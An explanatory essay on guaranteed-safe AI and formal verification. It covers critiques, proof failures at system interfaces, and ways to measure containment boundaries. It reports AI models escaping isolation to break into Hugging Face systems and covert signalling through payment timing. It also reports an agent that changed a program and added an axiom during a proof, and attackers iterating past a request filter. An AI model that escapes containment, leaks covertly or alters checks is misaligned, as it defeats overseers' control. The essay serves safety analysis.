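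The proof only has to cover the next couple of steps, whatever the advanced controller's goal is. But it depends on how well the brakes work. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 80 metres to stop, so with 65 metres left it is already too late. The monitor would have had to detect the water earlier. At Warsaw, the airliner's crew and software similarly failed to detect the runway conditions in time.

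Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, commented on Ammann's post that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This would be a good objection to an unconditional guarantee, but the guarantees here have the form "if E, then R", so it makes sense to monitor for signs that E has become false. Hatfield-Dodds makes a stronger objection when he doubts that people can find an E that is both true and strong enough to be useful.

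### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson developed this doubt at length in a 2024 essay, which Ammann considers one of the two most substantial critiques she knows. Among other things, he disputed the idea that a DNA synthesis machine could be proven to make nothing dangerous. He argued that predicting how a new virus will affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. A leading 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require a map of it to start from, and Google researchers had needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one cubic millimetre of brain tissue, about a millionth of a whole brain.

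Ammann replies that this confuses predicting an illness with ruling one out. She suggests that examining each of a virus's proteins together with each protein on the surface of human cells, and finding that no pair lets the virus into a cell, would be enough to guarantee that it cannot infect people. This check involves patches of cell surface about 100 nanometres in radius instead of whole bodies. It would reject some useful gene therapies, and she says that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

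Her reply answers the argument about simulating bodies, but the proof would still need the premise that viruses get in only by the routes examined. Hatfield-Dodds thinks biologists know far too little to supply such premises. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that the function of much human RNA is unknown, and likens what the proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson also pointed out that DNA can do harm without being a virus, for example if somebody inserts it directly into human cells.

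Steve Omohundro, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He would have a biosafety board approve a list of sequences, and prove only that the machine makes nothing else. This is much easier because it replaces a requirement about human bodies with a condition on the machine. Safety then depends on the list, and the machine can't make a useful sequence until the board approves it. This aim is also more modest than the one in his 2023 paper with the physicist Max Tegmark, which referred to designs that were "provably safe for humans".

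Dickson raised another problem that applies even to the list. A buyer may have a valid proof about a machine but be unable to tell whether the machine in front of her matches the one in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification, so somebody would have to keep inspecting it. This counts against Dalrymple and colleagues' hope that rival companies or countries could rely on such proofs with very little trust in one another. Omohundro accepts that protecting hardware against physical attack requires proofs beyond today's common practice.

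Dickson overstated his opponents' claims when he wrote that they mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. As Martinez Suñe replied, the specification can allow a stated probability of harm. If it does, the designers have to defend the probabilities in the environment model.

Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. She concedes that it fits poorly where the outcome depends on what particular people do, unless their differences average out across a large group. Ten thousand households switching on their kettles are fairly predictable together, for example, but one patient reading medical advice is not. She also thinks formal safety specifications for chatbots look intractable.

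### People who respond to the system

Simulating groundwater doesn't change how it behaves, but people may change their habits because of a new system, as Jackson warned. An accurate measurement of their habits from before the system arrived can therefore be misleading about their habits afterward.

Suppose a hospital finds that its nurses notice 90% of wrong doses, and then introduces an assistant that recommends a wrong dose once in 1,000 times. The hospital expects 1 in 10,000 recommendations to lead to a patient receiving a wrong dose. After months of good advice, the nurses check less carefully and notice only 60% of the errors, so the rate rises to 4 in 10,000. The supplier then halves the assistant's error rate to 1 in 2,000. If the nurses come to trust it so much that they notice only 20% of its errors, patients still receive wrong doses at a rate of 4 in 10,000.

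Adversaries cause a different problem, because they choose their cases. Suppose a filter for harmful requests to an AI model misses 1 in 10,000 in a random test. An attacker who keeps trying variations will eventually find one that gets through, and can then use it every time. The company can learn little about this attacker from the 3/n bound, because his requests are not a random sample. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer proofs, since a proof that covers every possible input also covers the ones an attacker chooses. But the proof protects only against attacks that the environment model includes. If it assumes that nurses enter the patient's weight correctly, an attacker can bribe a nurse to enter the wrong weight, and the guarantee no longer applies.

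To limit manipulation by the AI model itself, Ammann suggests asking only for solutions that the model can prove to be correct and unique. The model can then only give the one right answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. This works for a mathematics or scheduling problem with exactly one solution, but not for advice to a patient, where many answers are acceptable. A reader of Ammann's post also asked how anyone could construct a sound description of human psychology.

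When people adapt gradually, an organisation can measure their behaviour again while the system is in use. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff inspect and recording how many the staff notice. The hospital could occasionally have the assistant deliberately recommend a wrong dose, as long as other software blocked the dose if the nurse accepted it. Managers would then learn how often nurses catch mistakes now that they use the assistant.

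## Whether every effect passes through the described boundary

Proofs about isolation and information flow cover a system only up to its interface, so they do not have to describe how nurses or anyone else will behave. They depend on an assumption that *Containment Verification* calls effect exclusivity: every effect the installed system can have on the outside world is represented by some event in the description of its interface. If an effect is missing from that description, the proof is still valid but does not cover it.

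An event in the description can also represent an effect too coarsely. Suppose the university laboratory's description records each payment only by merchant and amount. A payment of €20 at 10.03 and one at 10.04 are then the same event in the proof, but the merchant can tell them apart. This doesn't matter for a spending limit, but it does for keeping survey answers secret, because the agent could use the time of payment to signal an answer to the merchant.

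### Faults at the edge of verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system stores copies of data on several computers and must keep the copies consistent when computers crash or messages get lost. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are known to be hard to program correctly.

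The researchers read each system's code, specifications and documentation to work out what it assumed, then tested those assumptions. They also built a tool that made the network and disk misbehave in realistic ways, such as delivering a message twice or saving only part of a record. When they found a fault in one system, they checked the others for it. They also checked for faults already known from systems without proofs.

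They found 16 faults:

| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside one request |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice and still meet its specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the proof software had crashed |
| Protocols | 0 | |

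The hidden commands came from a fault in Verdi. Its server separated commands by line breaks but did not check for line breaks inside the text a client sent. The server could therefore execute one request as several and then give wrong answers to later requests. The proof did not cover the code that turned incoming text into requests.

Another fault affected code that Verdi's developers had generated from the proved part. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory and crashed the server. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

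Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its detection of repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification did not cover this and did not consider it a fault. They did accept a fault in their build tool, which stopped reading the verifier's report too early and so would approve any program, even one that asserted something false, if the proof software crashed.

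The absence of protocol faults in the verified systems is good evidence that verification works. Four widely used systems without proofs had 12 reported protocol faults in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are mostly much larger and have far more users. But they found no protocol faults in the verified systems despite searching specifically for them, and their explanation is plausible: a proved component can violate its proved properties only if the programmers make a mistake in the code and a fault in the specification or verifier hides it. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, also had no faults in its connecting code.

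Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so their study does not show that these can be trusted. They acknowledge that they may have undercounted faults outside the code they read, so the concentration of faults at the interface partly reflects where they looked. They studied only three research prototypes, and they looked for faults that make a system crash, give wrong answers or pass verification when it shouldn't. An isolation proof depends more on whether anything can escape, possibly with an AI agent looking for a way out.

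### Routes that descriptions omit

Timing and shared hardware are the best-known omissions. The seL4 proof, by Trustworthy Systems, excludes timing. Concluding from the proof that no secret leaks at all requires assuming that the hardware description includes every channel, and the group says in *The Proof* that it knows this assumption is false. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the description, and the group adds that such proofs "can never be absolute".

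A description may also omit what the software beneath a containment layer can do. The layer typically runs on an unverified operating system, so a program that takes control of that system can bypass the layer. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went undisclosed for nearly ten years. According to an OpenAI technical report, in July 2026 AI models in one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

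Effects can also pass through people who read an output and act on it. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a simple teaching operating system. Their theorem specifies exactly what may appear on the screen after certain commands. But if the user runs an untrusted program in xv6's sandbox, that program may print anything until the machine restarts. It could print a perfect copy of the system's own prompt, and the user might then type in something meant for the system, even though the core of the operating system would still be safe.

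The description includes the start of this route, because text on a screen is an event at the interface, but it leaves out what the reader does next. No design can remove this effect from a system that is useful to its readers. The agent's report is useful to the laboratory's director only if its contents can change what she does or believes, and the agent can affect the world through those changes.

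The laboratory can limit the agent's influence on the director. Software could check every figure in the report against the survey data, so that the agent could not mislead her about those figures. But the agent would still choose which figures to include, and a misleading selection of true ones might persuade her to rent ten servers. A system that only controls equipment, such as one that balances a power grid, may produce no output that people read, but engineers then need a description of the equipment to prove anything about the system's effects.

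### Verifying more of the surroundings

Except where it concerns readers, the assumption covers much less than a description of society would. It is mostly about the connections, devices and passwords of particular machines, which one engineer can list and another can check. Governed MCP had to withdraw its claim of complete coverage after a recount, but the paths from agent to system could at least be counted, whereas nobody can count the ways patients might respond to advice. The list of paths also doesn't change just because people get used to the system, although a software update can change it.

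AI is also reducing the work needed to prove things about the software that such a list would otherwise take for granted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to help verify the whole core of xv6 in 102 days, including the time spent developing their method. Unlike the seL4 proof, theirs covers the assembly and start-up code, because it is about the compiled bytes running on a formal description of a RISC-V computer. In the process, they found 11 bugs in xv6.

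The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each of the program's 6,657 lines. Software checks the proof, but people still had to do much of the thinking. The instructions Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote for the agents were about three times as long as their paper, and the agents were bad at inventing useful abstractions. While trying to prove something about a function, one agent missed a bug in it, changed the program and added a new axiom. An automatic check lists the axioms the final theorem depends on, so people can look for such additions.

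Other results from 2026 suggest that costs are falling. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, estimates that this level of assurance has become 20 to 40 times cheaper. Hickey (2026) reports in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* that one researcher with ordinary AI subscriptions went in five weeks from application code, through a verified compiler, to a processor design that he sent for manufacture, and that no person reviewed the proofs.

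These proofs also have limits. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a case in which a proof was correct but nobody had specified the property that mattered. Anthropic's published proofs for 123 libraries cover 239 points of entry, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that the program will not crash on inputs smaller than 64 MB in a described RISC-V and Linux environment. The xv6 theorem covers which outputs may appear, but does not guarantee that any will, or that one program cannot leak data to another. The only outside events in its description are the power going on or off and the characters that pass through the console. Proofs that are easier to produce can therefore greatly reduce the amount of unverified software under a containment layer, but they do less to address shared hardware and do not address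 the people who read the output.

### Measuring how complete a boundary is

A search can show that a boundary is incomplete by finding one undescribed route, but finding none does not prove it complete. Still, researchers could learn much more about a given boundary from measurements than from its designers' confidence.

One method is to compare the description with the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short test programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and recorded the contents of 4 kilobytes of memory after each run. They then checked that their formal description allowed every recorded result. They found a bug in the processor description they had taken from RISC-V International, the body responsible for the standard. But these tests can reveal only differences that show up in the recorded memory, and the disk tests ran only on the emulator.

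Engineers can also break a program on purpose, as Fonseca and colleagues did when they disabled the code for repeated requests. If the laboratory deletes a check from its containment layer and the proof still succeeds, either the check was redundant or the policy is missing a rule. Fonseca and colleagues automated this and other tests in a toolkit that can detect 13 of their 16 faults.

The laboratory could estimate how many routes remain undiscovered with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search separately, one finds 12 undescribed routes and the other finds 10, and 8 of the routes are found by both. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's routes, so its 10 are probably about two-thirds of all the routes, which gives a total of 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one remains. If both teams had found only 2 of the same routes, the estimated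 total would be 60, of which they had found 20. The true number may be higher than the estimate, because both teams are likely to miss the most obscure routes.

Such searches would be easier to compare if they all followed the same standard. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank areas of work. Specifications for the most demanding kind of red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, came second for cost-effectiveness. Formal verification of security properties came ninth for importance. The report discloses a conflict of interest, since some of its authors work for a company that sells red-teaming.

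The laboratory can test secrecy without first listing the routes by which information could leak. It could run the agent 10,000 times, choosing at random between two sets of made-up survey answers, and let an outside observer record everything she can, including timing and power use. She then guesses which set the agent had in each run. If she guessed at random, she would be right about 5,000 times, with a 95% chance of being right between 4,902 and 5,098 times. If she is right 5,600 times, information about the answers is leaking, even if nobody knows how. If she does no better than chance, an observer with better instruments might still succeed.

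For the route through readers, the size of the effect is the useful thing to measure. The laboratory could randomly assign directors to receive either the agent's report or a plain table of the same figures, then compare how many servers each group rents.
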